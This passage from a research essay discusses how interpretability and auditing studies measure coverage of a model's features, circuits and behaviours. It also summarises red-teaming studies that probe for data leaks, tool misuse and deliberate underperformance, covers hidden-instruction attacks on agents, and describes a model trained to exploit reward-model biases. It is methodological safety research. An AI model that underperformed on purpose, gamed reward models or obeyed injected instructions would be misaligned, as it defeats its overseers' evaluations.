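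The theory also predicts that a general feature lost through splitting should return once the dictionary is large enough to hold it and its subtypes. In one of the models, the latent that best tracked texts beginning with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then improved at the largest sizes. But the dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many latents per text as the largest ones. The sparsity setting may therefore have caused the split.

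These results are compatible with the low overlap that Paulo and Belrose found. Peng and colleagues followed the latents of a small dictionary, which tend to represent common features, while Paulo and Belrose counted every latent in a large one. Stability may well be limited to common features. If so, auditors interested in everyday behaviour would have less reason to worry about instability than auditors looking for sabotage.

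Even if the theory is right, it doesn't yet supply a denominator. Peng and colleagues say M is unknown and probably very large. Their largest dictionaries also contain nested features, such as "food", "potatoes" and "hash browns", so the latents overlap and their shares of usage can't simply be added. Peng and colleagues have not tested the theory on models that write replies.

Counting features also requires deciding when two similar latents are one feature. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports "bundles" of latents for singular and plural nouns and verbs that behaved almost identically. Merging them would be justified if their directions have the same effect on the model's later computations, but nobody has yet devised a procedure for checking this from the weights.

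### From features to behaviours

A latent shows that the activations contain some pattern, but the pattern may not affect what the model writes. For example, a latent could be active whenever a text contains a compliment, even one the user gives to somebody else. To connect the latent with the model's own flattery, an auditor would have to switch it off across many prompts and check whether the model gives fewer compliments. OpenAI's "toxic persona" latent passed a test of this kind.

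Many latents have little effect on their own. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable and unstable latents from their reconstructions of GPT-2's activations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. Removing unstable latents did much less damage than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower activity. The test measures average prediction performance, so a latent that matters a great deal in a few rare situations could also appear unimportant.

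If researchers counted only latents that change the output, they would have to decide how large the change must be and which prompts to test. They would still have to group the latents. A compliment to a nurse may depend on one latent for her profession, another for praise and several for grammar, and none of these is the behaviour of flattering nurses.

### Latents as a denominator

Some researchers already use a dictionary of latents to measure coverage, though of tests and not of behaviour. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, ask which concepts a set of benchmarks leaves out. They treat each latent as a concept, run a model on the benchmark questions and calculate:

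coverage of a concept = its total activation / average total activation of all concepts

A score of 1 means that the benchmark activates the concept as much as it activates the average concept. The score for a set of benchmarks is the average of their individual scores. Across ten benchmarks run on Llama 3.1 8B, 314 concepts, about 1% of the dictionary, had practically no coverage. These included "The assistant explaining why it needs more information". Individual benchmarks had much larger gaps, and all but one missed at least 30% of the concepts.

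This is a practical way to find neglected topics, but activation is a lenient criterion for coverage, because a question can mention a concept without testing whether the model handles it well. One of the ten concepts with the highest coverage was discussion of English Premier League football, although the benchmarks were meant to test factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. Bohacek and colleagues therefore measure performance separately. They average the model's scores on the questions, giving more weight to those that activate the concept strongly. They warn that a low result may only mean that the concept appears in hard questions.

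The scores also depend on how finely the dictionary divides concepts. Suppose three concepts have total activations of 6, 3 and 0. The average is 3, so their coverage scores are 2, 1 and 0, and a third of the concepts are missing. If a larger dictionary splits the first concept into two with activations of 3 each, the average falls to 2.25. The second concept's score then rises from 1 to 1.33 and only a quarter of the concepts are missing, although the benchmark and the model are the same. Bohacek and colleagues took their dictionary, including its size, from a published autoencoder, and they note that it contains near-duplicates.

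Their main caveat is that the method can't detect concepts missing from the dictionary. If no latent represents sabotage, a set of benchmarks with no questions about sabotage can still score 100%.

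## Neuron groups and circuits

A compliment to a nurse may depend on several latents, so researchers could count circuits instead of individual components. A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce some output. If a behaviour is whatever one circuit does, two identical compliments are different behaviours when different circuits produce them, and two very different replies can be the same behaviour if the same circuit produces both.

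Circuits are one of several ways to describe a mechanism. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions researchers in the 1990s who described small networks as machines that move between a limited number of states. An inventory based on such states would have different entries from one based on circuits.

### Grouping predictions by their gradients

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that what a model learns comes in discrete pieces, such as a fact or a skill. They used gradients to find these pieces. The gradient for a prediction is a list of numbers, one for each of the model's weights, showing how a small change in that weight would affect the prediction error. If two predictions use the same part of the model, their gradients should point in similar directions.

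The researchers took 10,000 tokens that a very small Pythia model had predicted correctly with a probability of at least 90%, leaving out tokens that the model could have copied from earlier in the text. A clustering program sorted the tokens into 400 groups by the similarity of their gradients. Many groups were coherent. In one, the model was continuing numbered sequences, so the skill was the same even though the predicted tokens differed.

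Michaud and colleagues chose to sort tokens into 400 groups, and they say it is unclear in advance how many groups to use. They also say that putting each token in one group assumes the model used only one skill to predict it, which is probably unrealistic. When they compared Pythia models of different sizes, the prediction of a typical token improved at several sizes, as if several skills contributed to it.

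They also tried the method on a small network with a known list of skills, trained on 500 subtasks. They set the frequencies so that the tenth most common subtask was about 25 times rarer than the most common. The group sizes gave a ratio of about 13, so they were an inaccurate measure of how often the network used each skill, even though the skills were separate by design.

### Circuits for thousands of clusters

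Similar gradients suggest a shared mechanism but don't show what it is. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) automated the search for such mechanisms in a Pythia model with 70 million weights. They clustered the model's predictions in several ways, including by gradient, then searched for a circuit for each of thousands of clusters. The components of these circuits were mainly latents from sparse autoencoders. For each latent, the researchers estimated how much setting it to zero would change the probability of the correct token, and kept it if the effect exceeded a threshold. They selected connections between latents in the same way.

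Some clusters contained more than one mechanism. In one cluster, the model predicted "to" before a verb. For "They were excited to", it relied on latents for words such as "excited" that can come directly before "to". For "They asked us to", it relied on other latents, which respond to objects such as "us". This cluster would be one entry in an inventory of similar outputs but two in an inventory of mechanisms.

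Tasks that a grammarian would distinguish can also rely on mostly the same circuit features. In "The secretaries near the cars have", the model has to make the verb agree with a subject separated from it by a prepositional phrase. In "The athlete that the managers like does", a relative clause separates the subject and verb. The circuits for these two tasks shared over 85% of their features, so whether they count as one behaviour depends on how much overlap is required.

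The overlap may depend on the threshold for including a latent. At the threshold Marks and colleagues used to study the relative-clause circuit closely, the circuit had 86 components and accounted for only 21% of the model's performance on the task. A lower threshold would include more components, which the two circuits might or might not share.

### Finding neuron communities in Llama

Shilov and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, started from neurons instead of clusters of predictions. Single neurons are often hard to interpret, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the latents of sparse autoencoders. Shilov and colleagues searched the neurons in the model's MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process information at one position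 in the text, but not the attention layers, which move information between positions.

The first step was to score each neuron on each of ten million prompts. If h is the neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt, and p is the probability of the token that the model considers most likely to come next, then

score = |h × (rate of change of log p with h)|

A neuron's score approximates how much log p would change if the neuron were switched off. As a check, the researchers scored neurons on four kinds of arithmetic question. For each kind, the 40 highest-scoring neurons in one layer included 61% to 93% of the neurons that earlier work had linked to it.

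Next, they kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer for each prompt and linked neurons that often appeared together. Some neurons score highly on so many prompts that they often appear with others by chance, so the strength of a link is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which joint appearances exceed the number expected by chance. For example, if chance would produce 100 joint appearances with a standard deviation of 10, then 180 joint appearances have a z-score of 8, the minimum for a link.

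The third step divided this network of links into communities with a program called Leiden. The version they used favours groups with a high value of

total strength of links inside the group − γ × number of pairs in the group

where the researchers choose γ, the resolution. Suppose two trios of neurons have links of strength 600 within each trio and 100 between the trios. Merging the trios adds nine pairs. At γ = 64, each of these pairs adds 100 − 64 = 36 to the total, so the program merges the trios into one community. At γ = 128, each pair would subtract 28, so the trios stay separate. At γ = 1,024, even the trios fall apart. The model and the data are the same in all three cases.

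Shilov and colleagues ran the program at six resolutions from 32 to 1,024 and pooled the results, because no single resolution suited every mechanism. They removed 17 "always on" neurons, which were among the most important on more than 20% of prompts, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

Finally, they tested the communities on about ten million fresh prompts. They compared the model's original prediction with its prediction after switching neurons off, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero if the two predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. If the model was originally certain of a token, a divergence of 0.2 means that the token's probability has fallen to about 82%, and 0.7 means that it has fallen to about 50%. A community explained a prompt if it passed three tests in the same set of layers:

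| Test | Neurons switched off in those layers | Divergence required |
|---|---|---|
| The community is necessary | The community | At least 0.7 |
| The layers are necessary | Everything except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |
| The community is sufficient | Everything except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |

The layer test matters because almost any group would look sufficient in layers that contribute little to the prediction.

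### Six neurons after "an"

One community consists of six neurons, each in a different layer, that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". Given "Diagnostic services play an", the model's most likely next word is "essential", with a probability of 75%. Switching off the community makes "crucial" the most likely next word, with a probability of 33%.

Of the 20,339 prompts on which the full community passed the tests, 99.7% ended in "an". This shows that the community does little else, but it doesn't show that the community is responsible for most cases of the behaviour. The researchers therefore drew 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed the tests on them. Switching off the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. When the researchers instead kept only these six neurons and four always-on ones, out of the 86,016 in the six layers, the median was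 0.053. Switching off the community hardly affected a few prompts, including set expressions such as "to give you an example", where the model presumably has another way of producing the right word.

Grammar gives this behaviour an unusually clear boundary, since anyone can check whether a prompt ends in "an". Shilov and colleagues note that many other behaviours have unclear boundaries, so measuring how much of each one a community covers would require manual inspection, which is hard at scale.

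### How coverage depends on the definition

The share of prompts explained depends on how many resolutions the researchers pool, how many layers a community must account for, and how large it may be:

| Definition | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Best single resolution | 5.7% |
| Best two resolutions pooled | 8.1% |
| Six resolutions pooled | 10.3% |
| One community accounts for at least four layers | 8.7% |
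| One community accounts for at least twelve layers | 3.3% |
| Communities have at most 16 neurons | 6.7% |
| Communities have at most 16 neurons and account for at least eight layers | 2.5% |

Pooling nearly doubles coverage because some mechanisms show up at some resolutions but not others. It also gives each prompt more chances to match a community. But the gain levels off, and coverage reaches only 10.4% with all 14 resolutions the researchers tried. The pooled communities can overlap, so their number is not a count of separate behaviours. Coverage avoids this problem because each prompt counts once, however many communities explain it.

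To measure how much random groups would explain, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities in the same layer, keeping each community the same size. In a smaller run based on one million prompts, the shuffled communities explained 2.9% of test prompts and the real ones 9.9%. The real groupings clearly matter, but subtracting three points from 10.3% would not give a corrected figure, because the shuffled groups still consist of influential neurons. Some of these groups may pass because one neuron produces most of the effect, in which case the mechanism is real but the group is wrong.

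Coverage also depended on how neurons were scored. In the same run, coverage was 6.3% with scores based on gradients alone and less than 3% with scores based on activations alone, which was slightly below the coverage for the shuffled communities.

### Many phrases, few rules of grammar

Shilov and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sort communities into eight classes by function. It received the 5,281 communities from the best single resolution that explained at least ten prompts each:

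| Class | Share of explained prompts | Share of communities |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Holding back a particular token | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Formatting | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Grammar | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Completing a split word | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Vocabulary of a topic | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Other | 2.5% | 5.3% |

A grammar community explains about seven times as many prompts, on average, as a phrase community. The "each other" community applies only to that phrase, while the "an" community applies to every word that starts with a vowel. Count coverage would give the two equal weight. Usage is concentrated even among individual communities. Ten of them cover about 1.5% of all prompts, roughly a quarter of what the best single resolution covers.

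The communities could be classified differently. For example, "common phrases" includes choosing between "of", "for" and "to" after "demand", which could also be called grammar. Reclassifying such communities would change both columns of the table, even though the model and the communities stayed the same. Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad, and they treat the table, unlike the coverage figures, as an illustration.

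### Part of one prediction

A prompt counts as "explained" if a community accounts for what at least one layer's neurons contribute to the prediction of one token. The rest of the model runs as usual during the test. In the example about diagnostic services, the six neurons explain why the next word starts with a vowel but not why it means something like "important", since the model's first choice without them, "crucial", means much the same. So the 10.3% is a share of predictions that are partly explained.

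Shilov and colleagues list other limits. At any one resolution, each neuron belongs to only one community, although it may take part in several mechanisms. They also examined neurons only at the last position of the prompt, which for "2+5=" would miss neurons that process the numbers at earlier positions. And a prompt without a community may still have a mechanism with few neurons that the method missed, perhaps because the data contained too few similar prompts. So the 10.3% is not an upper bound on what small groups of neurons can explain.

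Switching neurons off can also be misleading about what they do. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked a small Qwen model to choose between two capital cities. Switching off 12 selected neurons reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while switching off random neurons hardly affected it. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The neurons carried a nearly constant signal that the model needed for all these questions, and they showed no sign of carrying information about the particular city. In Llama, removing the always-on neurons guards against the most extreme cases of this problem. Swapping activations between prompts, as Yavuz did, would show whether any of the remaining communities have it too.

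### Anthropic's quarter of prompts

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) report a higher figure for a different method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. They write that the graphs provided "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried".

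To make a graph, the researchers replace Haiku's MLP neurons with 30 million learned features that approximate the same computation. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), the companion paper on methods, calls the result a "replacement model". They trace the features that led to a particular token, remove those with little influence and group related ones by hand. They then test their account by changing the features in Haiku itself. For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph shows a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

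The figure of a quarter is an informal estimate, and Lindsey and colleagues say it is hard to quantify precisely. They report no sampling rule for the prompts and no outside judge, so the people who chose the prompts apparently also decided which results were satisfying. Another team might have reached a different figure by trying harder prompts or being easier to satisfy. They also call their published examples "undoubtedly a biased sample" and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The figure therefore measures how often an investigation was worthwhile, and is only weak evidence of how many of Haiku's behaviours anyone has found.

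### Redundant and shared mechanisms

Counting mechanisms would be a good way to count behaviours if the two matched one to one. The "an" community gives reason to doubt that they do. Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets of its six neurons on 100 prompts. Switching off any one neuron left the average divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, so no single neuron was essential. A pair from layers 5 and 14 did almost as well as all six, with a divergence of 0.07. Another pair, from layers 5 and 12, had a divergence of about 0.2, even though it excluded the neuron that was strongest on its own. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". By contrast, in a community that copies words from earlier in the prompt, losing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

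Yavuz looked for groups of neurons that could entirely replace one another, using questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and a model has to identify Simba along the way. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to the activations they had when the model was asked only who the main character is. Across three small models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

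This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had a weak preference for the right answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where the preference was stronger. Yavuz chose the dividing line between weak and strong after seeing some of the results. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a weak preference is easy to overturn. Some apparent redundancy may therefore come from the test, which measures only whether the answer changes.

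Larger searches are possible in tiny networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, a circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations, in which its neurons stood for different combinations of logical steps such as AND and OR. Many of the 85 circuits probably overlap, so the network need not contain 85 separate mechanisms. But the usual criterion, that a circuit reproduces the network's output, does not narrow them to one, and they report that preferring the smallest circuit didn't either.

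Language models may be less ambiguous than this. In the same study, networks that had to learn several tasks at once had fewer valid explanations, up to about four tasks, and language models learn many. But the number of explanations rose steeply with network size. Yavuz also cites a 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues, who found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models.

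Several mechanisms can also contribute to one response at once. Lindsey and colleagues call such parallel mechanisms "the rule, not the exception". In the Dallas example, a direct path from Dallas to Austin runs alongside the one through Texas. They found another case in the version of Haiku that Anthropic had trained to exploit reward models' biases. Asked for the best ingredient for a soup, it answered "Chocolate". One path to this answer ran through features for reward-model biases. A stronger one ran directly from features for cooking, as if the model had also acquired a simple habit of mentioning chocolate. Strongly suppressing the reward-model features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

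One mechanism can serve several behaviours, too. A community of 42 neurons in Llama helps the model complete "2*8=", find a prime factor of 799 and convert 112 kilometres into miles. A user would probably count these as three separate abilities. Such sharing also makes mechanisms hard to separate physically. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) notes that moving the circuits for one task into a smaller network is difficult because features are spread across many components.

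Researchers could define a mechanism by what it does, regardless of which neurons do it. The "an" community would then count once, however many of its pairs are sufficient. But researchers would still need a rule for when two mechanisms do the same thing. On the soup question, both of Haiku's paths promote chocolate, but only one runs through what the model has learned about reward models, so they could count as one mechanism or two.

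## Comparing coverage figures from different studies

Neuron communities explain 10.3% of prompts in Llama, while attribution graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts that Anthropic's researchers tried on Haiku. This does not mean that attribution graphs find more than twice as much. The two figures come from different models and different prompts, and success means passing fixed thresholds in one case and satisfying the researchers in the other. Other published figures differ in as many ways:

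| Source and figure | Unit | Numerator | Denominator | Found criterion | Situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, 10.3% | Neuron community | Prompts that a community explains | About ten million prompts | Three switching-off tests, in at least one layer | Next token in web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text |
| Lindsey and colleagues, about 25% | Mechanism behind one output | Prompts that gave insight | Prompts tried | The researchers' own judgement | Prompts of the researchers' choice |
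| *AuditBench*, 58.0% | Planted behaviour | Successful runs | All runs, 16 for each of 56 models | One of ten guesses matches | Prompts from an investigating agent and its tools |
| Anthropic's auditing agents, 13% | Hidden goal | Runs that uncovered the goal | All runs | The agent identifies the goal | One specially trained Haiku |
| Shenoy and colleagues, 31% | Planted bias | 16 biases | 52 biases | The model admits to the bias | 100 general questions |
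| Dietz and colleagues, 96.6% | Reply | Flagged replies | Replies that exploit a bias | The "honest persona" flags the reply | Replies from the same model as in the row above |
| Li, Xin and colleagues, 59% | Theorem | 702 theorems | 1,189 theorems (estimated) | A web page verifies the theorem | 30,000 requests to GPT-4o |
| Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues, 99.2% | Label for an action | Fields with a defined label | All fields | Any label except "unknown" applies | Recordings of people and agents at a computer |
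| Bohacek and colleagues, about 99% | Latent | Latents that the tests activate | All latents in one dictionary | More than negligible activity | Ten benchmarks |
| Lu and colleagues, 19% to 34% | Persona direction | Variance along persona directions | All variance in activations | None | 18,777 chat replies |

Only the figures for biases, theorems and latents are shares of distinct kinds of thing. Researchers chose the total number of biases and latents, but estimated the total number of theorems. The figure from Dietz and colleagues is also a ratio of counts, but it counts individual replies, many of which can exploit the same bias. The two audit figures are shares of runs, and the figure for personas is a share of variance.

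### Harm categories in red-teaming

Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find its failures. Red-teamers often start from a list of harms, which gives them a denominator without a list of the model's behaviours. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, searched an open OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, for failures in six categories, including leaking data, misusing tools and deliberately underperforming. They define coverage as

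coverage = categories in which at least one prompt scores above a threshold / all categories

A single prompt is therefore enough to cover a category. Wei and colleagues also give the number of validated failures that each method found in each category, so we can see what happens under a stricter rule that requires five:

| Method | Failures found | Categories with at least one | Categories with at least five |
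|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' search program | 47 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier attack generator | 23 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Ready-made attack templates | 18 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Three human experts | 12 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Random prompts | 5 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Under the lenient rule, the templates and the search program both cover all six categories, although the program found more than twice as many failures. Under the stricter rule, which requires at least five failures in a category, the templates cover one category and the program still covers all six. This minimum happens to favour the program, because its smallest category contains exactly five failures. With a minimum of six, it would cover five categories.

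The program's full coverage is also partly a result of its design, which required it to cover at least 80% of the categories while it searched. When Wei and colleagues removed this requirement, the program still found 44 failures, but in only two categories. That is nearly nine times as many failures as the random prompts found, with half the coverage.

A set of tests can cover every item on two lists but miss some combinations of those items. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) describes a program that generates attacks on AI agents and sorts them by nine kinds of risk and twelve attack strategies. The program's first 500 successful attacks covered every risk and every strategy, but not all 108 combinations of the two. The program had covered just over 95 combinations (about 88%) with one type of attack and just over 65 (about 60%) with another.

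Studies also draw up their lists differently. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on malicious instructions hidden in text that agents read, notes that earlier studies each measured diversity over their own set of strategies. Full coverage may be much easier to reach with four broad strategies than with twelve narrow ones.

### Facts about a game board

Board games provide a list of things a model should keep track of. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of two small language models, one trained only on records of chess games and the other only on records of Othello games. Both models represent the state of the board, so a good autoencoder should have latents for facts such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece, which makes 768 such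 facts. Othello has 64 squares and discs of two colours, which makes 128.

To measure how well a latent detects a fact, the researchers treated the latent as "on" when its activity exceeded a set fraction of its maximum, and calculated

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Coverage is the F1 of the best latent for each fact, averaged over all the facts. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the fact is true when the latent is on) and recall (how often the latent is on when the fact is true). The best chess dictionary scored 0.48. It could have got that score by detecting about half the facts perfectly and missing the others, or by detecting every fact with an F1 of about 0.48, so the score is not the share of facts it contained.

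Karvonen and colleagues also measured board reconstruction, which can combine several latents to recover one fact about the board. For example, three latents might each respond to a knight on f3 in a different set of openings. If each one activates only when a knight is on f3, and does so in 30% of those cases, each has an F1 of 0.46. Together they cover 90% of the cases, for an F1 of 0.95. In the study, the best reconstruction score for chess was 0.85.

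The choice between these two criteria can reverse a ranking. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025), Yang, Venhoff and colleagues applied both criteria, using the same list of facts, to the neurons of chess models with different designs. PEER scored higher than Monet-VD on coverage (0.323 to 0.283) but lower on reconstruction (0.426 to 0.482).

A low score may also be due to the model rather than the dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues tested strategic concepts as well as piece positions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that on 6 of 15 such concepts, even linear probes had an F1 below 0.95, and that the dictionaries did worst on the same concepts. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples, so a low F1 suggests that the model represents the concept only weakly. High scores need checking too. When pieces on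 their starting squares counted, reconstruction reached 0.52 in the chess model's first layer, even though probes find little information about the board there.

The chess test may also miss differences between training methods. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports no significant difference between nested dictionaries and four other designs on this test, although nesting reduced absorption elsewhere.

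### When every answer is known

Some puzzles have a finite number of solutions, so a program can list them all. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HypoSpace*, asked language models for diagrams of cause and effect that fit a set of experimental results. Two diagrams counted as the same if they had the same arrows between the same labelled points. They also asked for arrangements of stacked blocks that fit a view from above. The models found these shares of the valid solutions:

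| Model | Diagrams (160 solutions) | Blocks (125 solutions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.2% |
| Grok 4 | 57.7% | 79.2% |

The three models rank in opposite orders on the two puzzles. These figures are shares of the possible answers to a question, not of a model's behaviours. Still, the choice of situations to sample can change a ranking even when the denominator includes every possible answer and the rule for counting two answers as the same is exact.

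### Why there is no conversion factor

Researchers could convert a share of triggers into a share of personas only if every persona had the same number of triggers, but the number varies. An ingratiating persona might be triggered by any profession a user mentions, while a mystical one might appear only when the conversation turns to consciousness.

The units also overlap instead of nesting. A request for feedback on a poem could bring out an ingratiating persona in one conversation and a sarcastic one in another, so the same trigger belongs under both personas. A latent for nursing may contribute to compliments to nurses, advice about injections and stories set in hospitals. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) describes the same pattern in attacks on models, where several styles can produce one category of harm and one style can target several categories.

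Even when the units nest, readers can infer little about coverage of one unit from coverage of the other. Suppose a model has five personas and 100 triggers, and each trigger belongs to one persona. One persona has 80 triggers and the others have five each. A method gets credit for a persona once it finds any of that persona's triggers. A method that has found 20% of the personas may therefore have found anywhere from 1% to 80% of the triggers. If it has found 20% of the triggers, it may have found as few as one persona or as many as all five.

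### A reversal of rank

Two methods now search this model. Method A finds all 80 triggers of the large persona and nothing else. Method B finds one trigger in each persona. Their coverage depends on the unit and on how many of a persona's triggers a method must find to get credit for the persona:

| What counts | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | 80% | 5% |
| Personas, if one trigger is enough | 20% | 100% |
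| Personas, if a method must find a fifth of the triggers | 20% | 80% |
| Personas, if a method must find half of the triggers | 20% | 0% |

Method A finds far more triggers than B, but B finds far more personas if one trigger is enough to count a persona as found. B's lead depends on that lenient rule. If the rule required half of a persona's triggers, B would need 40 in the large persona and three in each small one. It has only one in each, so its persona coverage would fall to zero and A would be ahead on both units. If the rule required a fifth, B would still get credit for the small personas, which have five triggers each, but not for the large one.

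Coverage measured in triggers and coverage measured in personas can differ even further when a trigger acts through several personas. If one trigger brought out all five personas at different times, a method that found only that trigger could cover 1% of the triggers and 100% of the personas.

### What a comparison requires

Someone who knows only that A found 80% of the triggers and B found all the personas cannot tell which method found more. With the full list of triggers, they could calculate every row of the table. A comparison between figures for different units needs:

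- The same model, because one model may have fewer behaviours than another, or behaviours that are easier to find.
- The same sample of situations, because a behaviour that is common in one sample may be absent from another.
- The same found criterion, in a form that applies to both units. "Half of the triggers" would work for personas if both studies also agreed on when a trigger counts as found.
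- A table recording which units of one kind fall under which units of the other, including any that fall under several.

If the aim is to compare methods, they should also have made the same effort. Suppose a puzzle has M solutions and each attempt is equally likely to produce any of them. After N independent attempts, the expected coverage is

1 − (1 − 1/M)ᴺ

If each attempt is equally likely to produce any of 160 solutions, a method will find on average 63% of them after 160 attempts and 95% after 480. One study could therefore report much higher coverage than another that used the same method, only because it made three times as many attempts.

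### Which published figures can be compared?

No two of the ten figures in the first table meet these conditions. The closest are the 31% and the 96.6%, which concern the same model and the same 52 planted biases, but the 31% is a share of biases and the 96.6% is a share of replies. To compare the two methods, researchers would need the number of flagged replies for each bias and a rule for how many flags count as finding that bias.

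Two studies of an Othello model use the same unit, so their coverage figures can be compared without conversion. The best dictionary in Karvonen and colleagues' 2024 study had a coverage of 0.52. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) applied the same test to the same model, with some dictionaries taken from the earlier study, and its best scores were near 0.5.

The agreement is reassuring, but the denominator is unclear. Cao and colleagues explain that the test divides by 192 facts, including whether each square is empty, but only the 128 facts about discs can count towards the score, so no dictionary can score above 128/192, or 0.667. They left this uncorrected to keep their figures comparable with those from 2024. But Karvonen and colleagues describe a list of 128 facts, and they report a coverage of 0.99 for linear probes on Othello, which would be impossible with a maximum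 of 0.667. If they divided by 192 for the dictionaries and by 128 for the probes, the dictionaries' score of 0.52 would become 0.52 × 192/128 = 0.78 on the probes' scale, and the gap would be 0.21 instead of 0.47.

Comparisons within one study are usually safer. In chess, the probes had a coverage of 0.98 and the best dictionary 0.48, with the same model, facts and criterion. The probes were trained on labelled boards, so the gap doesn't show that they are better at discovering unknown features. It does suggest that the model's activations contain much more information about the board than any single latent picks out. Similarly, Shilov and colleagues tested real and shuffled neuron communities on the same 852,263 prompts, so easier prompts can't explain why the real communities scored higher.

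Each of those comparisons uses a single unit. The best published case for comparing two different units is the red-teaming study by Wei and colleagues, in which five methods attacked the same model with the same number of queries. The published counts assign every failure to one category, so readers can rank the methods by failures or by categories covered, and can change how many failures are needed to cover a category. Only the category figures are coverage figures, because nobody knows how many failures the model has in total.

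## Methods for choosing a unit

Coverage figures would be easier to compare if researchers shared a method for choosing the unit. They could report coverage at every level of detail, count two similar behaviours as less than two, keep only the distinctions that help to predict something, or choose the unit to suit the purpose of the count. One test of a method is whether two teams applying it independently to the same model would get the same denominator.

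### Coverage at every level of detail

Researchers who don't want to choose one level of detail can report a curve. They first need a distance between any two cases, such as how far apart two replies are in an embedding. For each distance e, they then work out

N(e) = the smallest number of groups such that every case lies within e of its group's centre

Suppose a program scores ten replies from 0 to 100 for how effusive they are, and the scores are 0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12, 40, 41, 42 and 100. The distance between two replies is the difference in their scores, and each centre must be one of the replies. A method has found the replies that scored 1 and 11, and it gets credit for a group if it has found any reply in it:

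| e | N(e) | Count coverage | Usage-weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 4 | 50% | 60% |
| 10 | 3 | 33% | 60% |
| 30 | 2 | 50% | 90% |
| 58 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

A team that reported only one row could give almost any figure, but the whole table shows how much the figure depends on e. The curve also shows where the count is stable. N(e) is 4 for every e from 1 to just under 10, so two teams with quite different cut-offs in that range would both count four groups. A long flat stretch like this means the data have gaps, much like Skinner's "natural lines of fracture". Kleinberg's impossibility theorem does not apply to the whole curve, because it concerns methods that return a single partition.

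In *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) similarly suggest analysing animal behaviour at several levels of detail and reporting the results for each.

The curve's weakness is that researchers still have to choose how to measure distance. An embedding that mainly reflects topic would place a compliment to a nurse near advice about injections, while one that mainly reflects tone would place it near a compliment to a teacher. The resulting curves could have flat stretches at different numbers of groups. A single odd reply can also raise N(e) over a wide range of e, as the reply that scored 100 does here. Researchers could ignore the most isolated 1% of cases, but those may include the rare behaviours that an auditor most wants to find.

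### Counting by similarity

Ecologists have a way to count two similar things as more than one but less than two. Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, object that the usual measures rate six species of barnacle as no less diverse than six dramatically different species. They give each pair of species i and j a similarity Zᵢⱼ, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. If pᵢ is the share of individuals that belong to species i, then

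effective number = 1 / Σ pᵢ pⱼ Zᵢⱼ

where the sum runs over all pairs, including each species paired with itself. The sum is the average similarity of two individuals drawn at random. If S species are equally common and have nothing in common, the effective number is S.

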